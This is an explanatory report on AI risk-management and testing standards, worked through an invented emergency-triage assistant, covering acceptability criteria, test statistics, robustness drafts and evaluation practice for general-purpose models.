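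Under ISO 14971, if a risk exceeds the criteria and further controls cannot practicably reduce it, the manufacturer can gather evidence that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. The European draft has no clause called "benefit-risk analysis", the name ISO 14971 uses for this step. If the assistant exceeded its limit but shortened the wait for thousands of people in pain, the company would have no obvious way to count that benefit at the end, so it should consider benefits when it sets the criteria.

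A risk management review follows, and then the company collects information, reviews it and acts on it, both before and after release. The company can check the assistant's logs to see how often nurses overrule it, and hospitals can report serious incidents, which under the AI Act include deaths and serious harm to health. Suppose that after six months and 40,000 arrivals, the hospitals have reported nine people seriously harmed after a wrong label. If the rate of harm were at the limit of 10 per 100,000, the company would expect four cases, and chance alone would produce nine or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The company should therefore find out whether nurses still do the second look, and suspend the product if it cannot fix the cause quickly.

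### Measurements that the process leaves to the company

The draft has one normative reference (a document whose content counts as part of the requirements), which is the companion draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Almost every step needs a number, but the draft has no normative reference to a standard on measuring accuracy or calculating uncertainty.

| Step in prEN 18228 | What the triage company has to measure | Question of method it has to settle |
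|---|---|---|
| Acceptability criteria (4.4) | Serious harm under current triage | Which hospitals to include, and who decides that the wait caused the harm |
| Foreseeable misuse (6.2.2) | How often nurses enter patients the assistant was not built for | Whether to observe nurses, ask them or search the logs |
| Risk estimation (6.3) | Share of long waits that end in serious harm | How to estimate it without making anyone wait on purpose |
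| Testing (8) | Share of urgent patients the assistant catches | How many patients to test, and who decides which of them were urgent |
| Verification of controls (9.2) | Share of mistakes that nurses notice | Whether nurses are more careful when someone is watching |
| Overall residual risk (10) | Harm from all hazards together | How to combine hazards that interact or differ in kind |
| Post-market information (12) | Harm in ordinary use | How to find missed patients whom nobody reported |

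The last row is probably the hardest, because a patient who gives up waiting, goes home and dies there may never appear in the hospital's data as a triage error. For the testing row, the committee SC 42 has a project on quantifying uncertainty in AI systems, but ISO lists it at an early stage.

### Why learned models lack a failure rate

Engineers who build safety equipment often have numbers to put into a risk calculation. IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four levels. A function that acts only occasionally fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times when needed at the lowest level, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times at the highest.

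These figures work well for hardware such as relays, because a manufacturer can run many identical relays and count how many wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake causes a failure every time the same conditions come up. For software, IEC 61508 therefore requires strict methods of specifying, writing and checking the program instead of a random failure rate, and the methods become stricter at higher levels.

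Neither approach suits a learned model. Nobody wrote a specification of the right label for every possible note, and a reviewer cannot trace a wrong label to a faulty line of code. A tester can measure an error rate, but it depends on the patients in the test as well as on the model. An assistant that misses 2 per cent at one hospital might miss 6 per cent at another where nurses use different abbreviations. Engineers know which conditions, such as temperature, affect the failure rate of a relay, but no one has a complete list of the conditions that matter for a language model.

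The model's errors also tend to cluster. If the word "indigestion" leads to an error once, it will probably do so again, so a second copy of the model would be a poor check on the first. An update from the supplier can make earlier test results obsolete.

Even with a stable model and typical patients, showing that a failure rate is low requires a very large test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in *n* cases, a tester needs about 3*n* cases without a failure, or about 30,000 cases for a rate of 1 in 10,000. An ordinary test can check the triage criterion only because the criterion is so modest. An assistant that just meets it misses 1 urgent patient in 10, which would put it at the edge of the lowest level in IEC 61508.

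ISO/IEC TR 5469, a Technical Report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for the first class. They are not enough for the second, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. No known set of methods is enough for the third. A large language model probably belongs in the third class today, which is a good reason to keep safety functions outside it. For example, a company can completely test a fixed rule based on pulse rate in an afternoon, although that rule would not help a man having a heart attack with a pulse of 88.

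The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to ISO's list in June 2026, the comment period on the committee drafts of all three parts had closed, but none had been published.

### Risk to an organisation

Some documents on AI risk use the word "risk" in a different sense. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI. The European draft is explicitly not for managing the risks that organisations face, and it has an annex on ISO 31000.

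If the assistant misses a heart attack, the company could face a lawsuit and lose a contract. Liability insurance reduces that risk to the company but doesn't protect the patient, so the risk in the product-safety sense is unchanged. By contrast, a rival's launch of a cheaper assistant is a serious risk under ISO 31000 but not a risk under prEN 18228.

NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft that considers risk from the organisation's point of view. The draft covers risk from information technology, including AI, and helps organisations express that risk in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can divide money between competing risks. This is sensible for running a company, but it allows an injury to rank below a delay that costs the company more.

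The two approaches overlap in practice, because an organisation can make patient safety one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 lists safety and fairness among the objectives to consider. The triage company could use the standard to run its business, but following it well would not be evidence that the risk to patients is acceptable. The standard is also guidance, so it contains no requirements to conform to.

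### The NIST framework and its new draft

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary document from January 2023, covers risks to individuals, organisations and society together. It has four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and training. The triage company would name the person who can stop a release.
- Map establishes the context. The company would describe the emergency department, the nurses and the patients, and list what could go wrong.
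- Measure covers choosing metrics, testing the system and tracking known risks. The 90 per cent criterion and the test against it belong here.
- Manage covers ranking the risks, responding to them and deciding whether to go ahead.

Version 1.0 doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance either, so the lax competitor could use the framework as easily as the European draft. NIST says more than 240 organisations contributed to it, and they were unlikely to agree on a number. The Measure function usefully calls for organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure. The triage company could record there that it has no figure for patients who give up and go home.

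NIST's December 2026 draft of version 2.0 keeps the basic structure of four functions and replaces "AI" with "SI" in the title. NIST apparently still considers it a major revision of version 1.0, because the *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (2022), an early version of the original framework, set the rule that the first number goes up when there is a major revision.

A binding American limit on AI risk is unlikely to follow. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, at the launch of September's "super intelligence" order, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A company that has organised its work under the four functions can keep them, but it should wait for the final text before rewriting its procedures. If it sells the assistant in Europe, it will also have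 to meet the AI Act's risk management requirements. It could choose to show that it meets them by following prEN 18228 once that standard is finished.

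## Testing whether a system does its intended job

Through its risk process, the triage company decided that the assistant must catch at least 90 per cent of urgent patients, with the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval at or above that figure. Before testing this, the company has to decide whose notes to use, who judges which patients were urgent, and how many patients are enough. The most direct guidance is the ISO/IEC Technical Specification TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). SC 42 wrote it with SC 7, the software committee. It contains requirements as well as advice, so a company can claim to comply with it.

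### From a requirement to a test plan

TS 42119-2 applies an older series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. Anyone who follows the specification must also follow part 2 of that series, on test processes, and part 3, on documents such as test plans and reports. Part 1 supplies general concepts, and part 4 supplies techniques for designing tests.

The company first names the test item, meaning the thing under test. The criterion applies to the whole assistant, so the assistant is the test item. A separate test of the language model helps to locate the errors. Suppose the model alone misses 18 of 200 urgent patients, and the fixed rule about pulse rates catches six of those (all the triage numbers here are invented). The model catches 91 per cent of urgent patients, and the whole assistant catches 94 per cent.

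The tester next sets a specific objective, such as "Find out whether the assistant catches at least 90 per cent of urgent adult cases at city hospitals". A vague objective such as "Evaluate accuracy" lets the tester choose a flattering metric after seeing the results. Before the test begins, the tester writes a test plan that lists the item being tested, the objective, the source of the notes, the number of patients and the rule for passing.

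The company also has to choose which tests to run, and TS 42119-2 bases this choice on risk. Testers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and give the most attention to the worst. The triage company can reuse much of its risk analysis here. However, the specification defines risk in terms of any "negative event", which could be a late launch. For guidance on managing risk, it refers to ISO/IEC 23894, the standard concerned with an organisation's objectives. The company could therefore comply while spending most of its test budget on risks to the schedule, so it should rank the problems by harm to patients.

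Testing cannot address every risk. No test before release will stop nurses from skipping the second look on a busy night a year later.

The specification arranges tests in levels, from small pieces of software to the complete product. It adds two levels for AI, data quality testing and model testing, which usually come after unit testing and before integration testing.

| Test level | What the triage company tests | Example |
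|---|---|---|
| Unit | The pulse rule | A pulse of 131 triggers the rule and a pulse of 130 does not |
| Data quality | The patient notes and their labels | The notes include night shifts and the hospital's own abbreviations |
| Model | The language model with its instructions | Share of urgent patients the model catches |
| Integration | The link to the patient records | The assistant opens the right patient's record |
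| System | The whole assistant | Share of urgent patients the assistant catches |
| Acceptance | The assistant in the nurses' hands | Nurses can read and overrule the label in a crowded department |

Data quality comes early because bad notes make every later result doubtful. The test notes have to be separate from the data that trained the model and from any data the company used to compare versions of the assistant. That is hard to guarantee with a model from another supplier. If the supplier trained it on published case reports, a test built from those reports would partly measure what the model had memorized. Unpublished hospital notes are safer, but if one of the company's developers reads them while rewriting the assistant's instructions, the assistant will probably become better at those notes than at new ones.

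### When the right output is uncertain

In the 29119 series, a test case consists of starting conditions, an input and an expected result. The tester runs the software and compares its output with the expected result. This works well for the pulse rule because anyone can work out what it should do with a pulse of 131.

With a learned model, the expected result for an input such as "dizzy since morning, pulse 95" is often someone's opinion. Testers usually substitute the label attached to each item in the test data. These labels are called ground truth, but a note in ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 warns that they do not always match the real-world value.

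The triage company could use the original nurse's decision as the label, but the assistant would then get credit for repeating the nurse's mistakes. If the company used the patient's outcome instead, someone who recovered because a doctor saw him at once might look as if he could have waited. A better method is to have three doctors read the full record, including what happened later, and vote. They will still disagree about some patients, and the company should report how often.

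A failed test case also means something different for a learned model. If the pulse rule fails once, a programmer has a fault to fix. Missing one heart attack is a serious error for the assistant, but the company has already accepted that the assistant will miss some urgent patients. The company can judge the assistant only by its results across many patients, which requires statistics as well as a list of passed and failed cases.

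Metamorphic testing checks a system without requiring the tester to know the right output for any input. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether it does. In a program that labels patients by urgency, changing "chest pain" to "pain in chest" should leave the label the same, and raising the pulse from 90 to 120 should never make a patient less urgent. These checks take little effort and can expose odd behaviour, but a program that marks everyone "not urgent" would pass both.

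### Choosing a metric

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (ISO/IEC TS 4213, 2022) covers metrics for systems that sort things into classes. Most of these metrics are calculated from a confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of right and wrong label. Suppose the company tests the assistant on 2,000 notes, with the same share of urgent patients as in the emergency department.

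| | Marked "urgent" | Marked "not urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 urgent patients | 188 (true positives) | 12 (false negatives) |
| 1,800 non-urgent patients | 360 (false positives) | 1,440 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity, which machine learning researchers usually call recall, is the share of urgent patients that the assistant catches:

Sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 188 / 200 = 94%

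Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients that it correctly marks as able to wait:

Specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 1,440 / 1,800 = 80%

Precision is the share of "urgent" labels that are correct:

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 188 / 548 = 34%

The company's criterion is for sensitivity because the hazard it is trying to limit is a missed urgent patient. The company also needs a criterion for specificity, since a program that marks everyone "urgent" has a sensitivity of 100 per cent. At a specificity of 80 per cent, the assistant would wrongly mark 18,000 of 100,000 arrivals as urgent, which might be more than the treatment rooms can take.

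Precision is easy to misread because it depends on the mix of patients. Two in three "urgent" labels are wrong here, mainly because most patients are not urgent. If the company tested the same assistant on 200 urgent and 200 non-urgent patients, it would expect only 40 false positives, and precision would rise to 82 per cent. A brochure that gives precision without the mix of patients is therefore not much use to a hospital.

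Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is an even worse measure for this purpose. The assistant scores 81 per cent, while a program that marks everyone "not urgent" scores 90 per cent. TS 4213 also includes the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, weighted equally, into one number. Equal weighting suits triage badly because missing a heart attack is far worse than giving a patient a bed they do not need.

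TS 4213 describes how to measure and report performance but does not set minimum scores. Its replacement, ISO/IEC DIS 4213, also describes methods, so a vendor's claim to have followed either one does not mean its product is accurate.

### 200 patients or 400

The assistant caught 94 per cent of the urgent patients in the test, which is above 90 per cent. Whether it passes depends on the confidence interval. The company uses the Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for rates close to 0 or 100 per cent. For an observed rate *p* among *n* patients, the two ends of the interval are:

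[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95 per cent confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 12 misses among 200 urgent patients, the interval runs from about 89.8 to 96.5 per cent. The lower end is below 90 per cent, so the test has not shown that the assistant meets the criterion.

If the company had tested 400 urgent patients and the assistant had missed 24, the rate would also be 94 per cent. But the interval would run from about 91.2 to 95.9 per cent, and the assistant would pass.

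The risk process set the limit, but whether this assistant could be expected to pass depended on the design of the test. The next table shows how often the assistant would pass with different numbers of patients if its true sensitivity were exactly 94 per cent.

| Urgent patients in the test | Most misses allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 28% |
| 200 | 11 | 46% |
| 400 | 28 | 83% |
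| 1,000 | 81 | Over 99% |

A larger test makes a good assistant more likely to pass but barely helps a poor one. An assistant with a true sensitivity of exactly 90 per cent would pass any of these tests only about 2 per cent of the time. A company that believes in its product therefore has a good reason to pay for a test with more patients. This can be expensive, since one in ten arrivals is urgent and doctors would have to label about 4,000 notes to find 400 urgent patients.

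With 200 patients, the result depended on a single label. If the doctors had decided that one of the 12 missed patients was not urgent, the assistant would have missed 11 of 199, and the lower end of the interval would have been 90.4 per cent. The company would then have passed without any change to the assistant. This is a strong reason for the doctors to finish labelling before they see the assistant's answers.

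Small groups are harder to test. The company also wants to apply the criterion to patients who speak the local language badly, who make up 5 per cent of urgent patients. A test of 400 urgent patients would include about 20 of them. Even if the assistant caught all 20, the lower end of the interval would be only 84 per cent, which is too low to pass. Even a perfect score would need at least 35 such patients to pass, and a realistic test needs several hundred. The company would have to search for them instead of taking patients as they come.

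A careless search for test cases can make a test too easy. Looking for urgent patients among those who went straight to intensive care would be quick, but it would mostly find obvious cases. The assistant might then catch 98 per cent of urgent patients in the test and far fewer at the hospital, and the confidence interval would not reflect this difference.

The company also cannot keep repeating the test until the assistant passes. An assistant whose true sensitivity is 90 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance of passing a single test, but a nearly 20 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. If the assistant fails on 200 patients, the company should write a new plan, test the assistant on 400 different patients, and report both results.

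Those results go into the test completion report, one of the documents in part 3 of the 29119 series. The report records what the testers did, where they departed from the plan, whether they met the criteria for finishing and which risks remain. For the first test, it should say that the assistant was "not shown to meet" the criterion rather than that it "does not meet" it, because the true rate could easily be above 90 per cent.

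TS 42119-2 also calls for testers to repeat the model tests periodically after release. One reason is concept drift, a change in the input data over time that makes a model perform worse. A winter flu epidemic could cause such drift in a triage system.

### Verification and validation

A passed test is evidence that the assistant meets the 90 per cent requirement, but the requirement might be wrong or incomplete. The 42119 series distinguishes verification, which confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A study of whether urgent patients reach a doctor sooner when nurses use the assistant would be validation. The assistant could pass verification and fail validation if, for example, its labels appeared on the screen two minutes after the nurse had decided.

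Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC 42119-3, will give guidance on both. ISO/IEC (2026) describes the second draft as covering "formal methods, simulation and evaluation". The draft applies to the whole life cycle. It also covers how ordinary components interact with AI components, which matters for a product that combines a language model with a fixed rule.

The triage company could use all three approaches. It could use a formal method, a mathematical proof about the software, to show that the "urgent" label from the pulse rule always overrides the model's label. It could simulate an evening with 80 arrivals and a failed link to the patient records, which would be unethical to stage with real patients. It could get the sensitivity figure by evaluating the assistant on real notes. A proof is the strongest evidence, but here it is feasible only for the simple parts of the assistant.

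The committee got the first draft of the document back from the final ballot stage in October 2025, and ISO still listed the second draft as under development in June 2026. MLCommons reports that parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. Those benchmarks could help the company choose a language model, but they cannot replace a test of the assistant on hospital notes.

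### Robustness to bad notes and unfamiliar hospitals

The test so far used ordinary notes. Robustness is an AI system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess robustness in neural networks, the type of model inside the triage assistant.

Part 1, a Technical Report, gives an overview. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises its three groups of methods. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops when the data is disturbed. Formal methods prove that an output stays within bounds, but only under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Part 2 covers formal methods in detail. Formal methods are easier to apply to a number such as a pulse than to a nurse's free text, because a tester can define "a slightly higher pulse" much more easily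 than "a slightly different note".

Part 3, on statistical methods, would be the most useful for the triage company, but it is still a draft. ISO/IEC circulated it in December 2025. The ballot ran until 27 April 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

Under the draft, a company first specifies the perturbations, or changes and disturbances in input, that the system should withstand. It then sets thresholds for acceptable performance and justifies them in writing. Testers later check each part of the system's domain, the range of inputs it is meant to process, against that part's threshold. They test perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations.

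Two changes to a system's input can worsen its performance much more together than separately. Suppose the company rewrites its 400 urgent notes with another hospital's abbreviations, and the assistant misses 26 patients instead of 24. With the original abbreviations but no pulse readings, it misses 28. It passes both tests, but with both changes it misses 52 and its sensitivity falls to 87 per cent.

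How serious this is depends on how common such notes are. If they make up 2 per cent of the total, overall sensitivity barely changes, but if the second hospital writes half its notes that way, the company should not sell the assistant there until it fixes the problem.

The draft from ISO/IEC (2025) distinguishes robustness inside a system's intended domain from robustness outside it. In one of its examples, a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany is tested inside its domain with background noise and outside it with an Austrian speaker. Even if the makers did not design the system for Austrians, users benefit from knowing how it behaves with them. For the triage assistant, a misspelled note about an adult is inside the domain and a note about a child is outside.

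If a company sets no thresholds at the beginning, the draft allows it to set them during development, using a baseline measurement. This is practical, since nobody knows in advance how much bad spelling will reduce a new model's performance, but it also allows a company to choose a threshold that its system already meets. The European risk management draft is meant to prevent this by having companies set the acceptability criteria first. The triage company can avoid the problem by using its 90 per cent criterion as the threshold from the start.

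If the company moves the model to different hardware after release, small changes in the arithmetic can alter its outputs, so the draft recommends checking the model against the thresholds. During operation, the company must regularly collect representative data and repeat the assessment, more often for higher-risk systems.

### The European draft and its change of number

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, without giving a figure. The planned European standard on this subject was prEN 18229-2, the second part of CEN's trustworthiness framework. In February 2026, ETUC described it as a draft with terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy and robustness. The working group had dealt with the last requests for changes in January and was about to send the text to the Commission, before public enquiry.

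The committee then reorganised the framework. By July, part 1 covered logging, part 2 transparency and part 3 human oversight, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Accuracy is now part 4 and robustness part 5. The German standards catalogue lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects. CEN's abstract for part 4 describes requirements and guidance on accuracy that are "not specific to any particular sector".

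Anyone looking for the text should be careful with the number, because one catalogue entry for CEN's part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency. Someone who goes by the title could buy the wrong document.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted special measures to make the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. Parts 4 and 5 will almost certainly miss that date. The committee can probably reuse much of the February text, but a public enquiry takes months and the Commission has to check the result. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers a robustness guide with practical recommendations. The guide is not legally binding and still refers to prEN 18229-2 by its old title.

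### Whether robustness needs a standard for each sector

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard on robustness will be too vague to apply. They think a robustness requirement means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The triage company could not use an instruction to be "robust to dissimilar inputs", but it can test whether sensitivity stays at 90 per cent or more when the pulse is missing.

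Their main illustration compares two medical studies whose tests would have been poor substitutes for each other. Both used the same general type of neural network to detect disease in images, and both measured how well the network separated sick from healthy patients before and after a disturbance. In the first, researchers looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested the network against six kinds of deliberate attack, in which someone alters an image slightly to cause a wrong answer. In the second, researchers looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. They trained the network on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones.

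The argument for general standards is that standards for the AI Act have to work in every sector the Act covers. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, favours a small number of horizontal requirements, which apply across sectors, with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. Writing a separate standard for each high-risk use would also take far longer, and JTC 21 has struggled to finish even its general standards. A new kind of product would have no standard until a committee wrote one. Companies that sell in several sectors would have to follow several documents, possibly with conflicting definitions.

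The JRC also expects its horizontal requirements to be prescriptive and clear enough for specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies allows specifications for particular sectors. Where a standard cannot cover every purpose, the request still calls for a range of technical options and guidance on applying them.

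The two medical studies show that good robustness tests differ between products. A horizontal standard might still work if it required every company to name its disturbances, justify the choice and test against them. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, dated a few weeks after the paper, does roughly that. However, a lax competitor could test its triage product against a few random typing errors, write a plausible justification and never try another hospital's abbreviations, and an inspector without experience of emergency departments might not notice.

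The paper proposes keeping the horizontal standards and adding a second layer for each field that lists likely disturbances and suitable tests. The standards bodies would maintain an online repository of good practice, where companies could suggest new methods between official updates. This seems the better arrangement for triage, provided the general standard comes first and the repository has an editor who can reject self-serving suggestions. A list for triage could be fairly short, perhaps starting with abbreviations, missing measurements and patients who struggle to describe their symptoms. Hospitals already know most of what belongs on it, so a hospital buying a system can include its own worst notes in the acceptance test without waiting for a committee.

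## Measuring what a general-purpose model can do

The 90 per cent criterion applies to the finished assistant, but the triage company has to choose a language model before it has an assistant to test. Suppose one supplier offers Model A and another offers Model B. Both models can write, translate and answer medical questions, and neither supplier designed its model for triage. The company hires an outside evaluator to find out which model is better at judging urgency from a nurse's note.

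Evaluators can draw on NIST's draft AI 800-2, from January 2026, and the *Best Practice* document from July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The three parts of NIST's draft cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's document builds on the draft and gives outside evaluators more detail on capability elicitation. NIST had not released a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026.

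Both documents cover automated evaluation, in which software questions a model and grades the answers, often with the help of a second model. Evaluations may use multiple-choice questions or open questions, which the software grades against a rubric that lists what an answer must contain to earn each score. Automation lets a small team put thousands of questions to several models and grade all the answers the same way. The network's document assumes that evaluators will use existing benchmarks instead of writing their own.

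### The objective and the construct

The evaluator begins by writing down the reason for the evaluation. "Compare two models for adult triage" and "find out whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers" require different benchmarks, settings and scoring. France's AI evaluation institute, in advice that UK AISI summarises, recommends working out which decision the evaluation will inform and what results would change it. If the company has already signed a contract for one of the two triage models, comparing them is probably a waste of money.

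Next, the evaluator defines the measurement construct, which is the ability the evaluation is supposed to measure. "Sorting adult emergency patients by urgency, using a note of up to 50 words" is a better definition than "medical ability", which is too vague. The evaluator should also state what the definition excludes, which in this example is children and telephone callers.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A benchmark of medical examination questions is a doubtful test of triage. The questions typically supply all the relevant facts and a few diagnoses to choose from, while triage means using a note that leaves out most of the facts to decide whether the patient can wait.

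A test can also measure abilities it was not meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) advises benchmark makers to measure the phenomenon of interest "and only the phenomenon". If the grading software accepts only the letter "C", it will mark Model B wrong for answering "The answer is C". The score then depends on both medical knowledge and the ability to follow a formatting rule.

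For similar reasons, the network advises evaluators to identify the components of a skill and measure them separately. In triage, the components include understanding abbreviations and recognising urgency. The company can fix a weakness in understanding abbreviations by adding a glossary to the model's instructions, but a weakness in recognising urgency is a reason to buy the other model.

A test also needs external validity, which means that its results hold in real use. A test built from carefully typed notes might measure a model's triage skill well but poorly predict its performance in a department where nurses type in a hurry.

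### Choosing benchmarks

The evaluator then surveys the public benchmarks, many of which come installed with evaluation software such as Inspect and Moonshot. For each candidate, the network advises recording what the benchmark's makers claim it measures and how accurate that claim is. It also advises reading some of the test items where possible. This helps because a benchmark named "emergency medicine" might consist mostly of questions about drug doses.

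A benchmark can measure a construct directly, as a set of real triage notes would measure skill at triage, or it can measure something related, as a medical examination would. If the benchmark is only related, the evaluator needs evidence that models that do well on it also do well on the construct. Doctors could help by judging which examination questions require the same reasoning as triage.

A benchmark's difficulty also affects how well it can compare models. Suppose Model A answers 196 of 200 questions correctly and Model B answers 194. The benchmark hardly separates them. Evaluators call such a benchmark saturated, and many reach this point as models improve. A benchmark on which both models do little better than guessing is just as useless for comparing them.

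A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that scores 70 per cent is close to the level of experienced triage nurses on this test if they score 72 per cent on the same questions, but far below it if they score 95 per cent. Testing enough nurses to get a reliable baseline is expensive.

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers leak into a model's training data. Suppose 60 of 200 questions were on a website that the supplier of Model A used for training. Model A gets all 60 right, along with 70 per cent of the other 140, for a total of 158, or 79 per cent. None of the questions were in Model B's training data, and it gets 75 per cent. Model A appears to be four points better, although it is five points worse on new questions. Training on a benchmark's format can also raise a score, even if no questions leaked.

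Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination, but an evaluator who tests a model on the supplier's servers sends the supplier the questions. Outsiders also cannot check private questions for mistakes. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about evaluations but would let evaluators withhold details that could contaminate a test or help someone misuse a model.

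The evaluator also has to consider how varied the questions are. If all 200 come from one textbook, the models' scores may reflect its author's habits, and adding 200 more from the same book would not help much.

### One prompt for all models or the best prompt for each

After choosing the benchmarks, the evaluator designs the protocol, which sets out the test items, prompt wording, model settings and scoring. The network gives three principles for protocol design: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled.

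Comparability is the hardest to achieve. The network separates grading answers from generating them. The same graders and scoring rules should apply to every model, so that a difference in score reflects a difference in the answers. Whether every model should also get the same prompt depends on the evaluation's objective. The table shows how much this choice can affect the results.

| | Model A | Model B |
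|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for both models | 84% | 76% |
| Best prompt found for each model | 86% | 89% |

A shared prompt keeps differences in the evaluator's effort from affecting the comparison between models. If an evaluator spends three days improving the prompt for Model B and an hour on the prompt for Model A, the difference in scores will partly reflect the extra time spent on Model B. A shared prompt also takes less work and makes the test easier for others to repeat.

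However, a shared prompt may favor one model over another. If it was written for an earlier version of Model A, it may still suit Model A better than other models. When a prompt works badly for a model, a low score is weak evidence about what that model can do.

The second row is more useful to the triage company, because its developers will rewrite the instructions for whichever model it buys. The first row is more useful to a hospital that wants to replace the model in a finished product without changing anything else. Anyone assessing a dangerous capability also needs the second row, since a determined person would not give up after one prompt. Evaluators can make the second comparison fairer by allowing the same number of attempts to improve each model's prompt, and they can report both rows.

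### Drawing out the capability

The network describes capability elicitation as an experimental process. The evaluator changes something, such as the instructions, the question format or the reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers), and checks whether the answers improve. Evaluators don't always need to find the highest possible score. To learn how well a model will work in an ordinary hospital, for example, they should use only settings that such a hospital would use.

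Evaluators underestimate a model when they do too little elicitation and overestimate it when they improve the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score. The network calls the latter "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

Much of the danger in reporting only a model's best score across several prompts comes from chance. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 60 questions, and the model's true success rate is 80 per cent with each prompt. If the results varied independently, the best of the 20 would probably score close to 90 per cent by luck, about ten points too high.

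The remedy is to divide the questions into three sets that do not overlap:

- The exploratory set has only two to five questions. The evaluator uses it to try things out by hand and see how the model behaves.
- The tuning set has 70 to 80 per cent of the questions. The evaluator uses it to compare prompts and settings.
- The evaluation set has the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. The evaluator does not look at it during tuning and uses it only for the final score.

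With a benchmark of 300 questions, that could mean 4 for exploration, 222 for tuning and 74 for the final score. A score based on 74 questions is imprecise. If the model answered 63 of them correctly, or 85 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 75 to 91 per cent. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. If 100 tuning questions are enough to choose a prompt, the evaluator should keep the remaining 196 for the final score.

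Evaluators should record every configuration they try, including the ones they reject. Otherwise a supplier could test a dozen configurations and publish only the best result. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that without well-designed evaluations, governments risk relying on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information. Companies buying a model face the same risk.

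Some settings are easy to overlook. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, but answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Providers may also run the same model differently: one may accept shorter inputs than another, or store the model's numbers with less precision to save money. The evaluator should therefore record the provider as well as the model's name.

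### Refusals and repeated attempts

General-purpose models sometimes refuse to answer because of their safeguards, so their scores depend on how the evaluator counts refusals. Suppose a model gets 200 questions about poisoning and overdoses. It answers 150 correctly and 20 wrongly, and refuses the other 30. Its score is 75 per cent if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, and about 88 per cent if the evaluator leaves them out. If the model had answered all 30 correctly, it would have scored 90 per cent.

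Which figure to use depends on the objective. If the triage assistant refuses, the nurse gets no label, so a refusal is a failure and 75 per cent is the right measure of the assistant's usefulness on such questions. When testing for a dangerous capability, counting refusals as inability could be a serious mistake, because someone who got round the safeguards might receive correct answers. The evaluator should record whether the safeguards were on and justify the choice. The network knows of no robust method for avoiding unintended refusals and recommends searching the records for them.

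The number of attempts also changes the result. A common measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time on a question has an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, but only a 16 per cent chance of solving it at least three times.

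The triage assistant labels each patient once, so the company needs the 30 per cent success rate for a single attempt. The 83 per cent chance of at least one success over repeated attempts is more relevant to someone assessing misuse, because an attacker who can check whether each attempt worked and easily try again needs to succeed only once. Similarly, the network suggests using averages to measure typical performance but worst-case statistics to assess risk.

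### Automatic graders

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with the correct one. For open questions, such as "Explain what the nurse should do next", evaluators often use a second language model to grade the answers. They should check its grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

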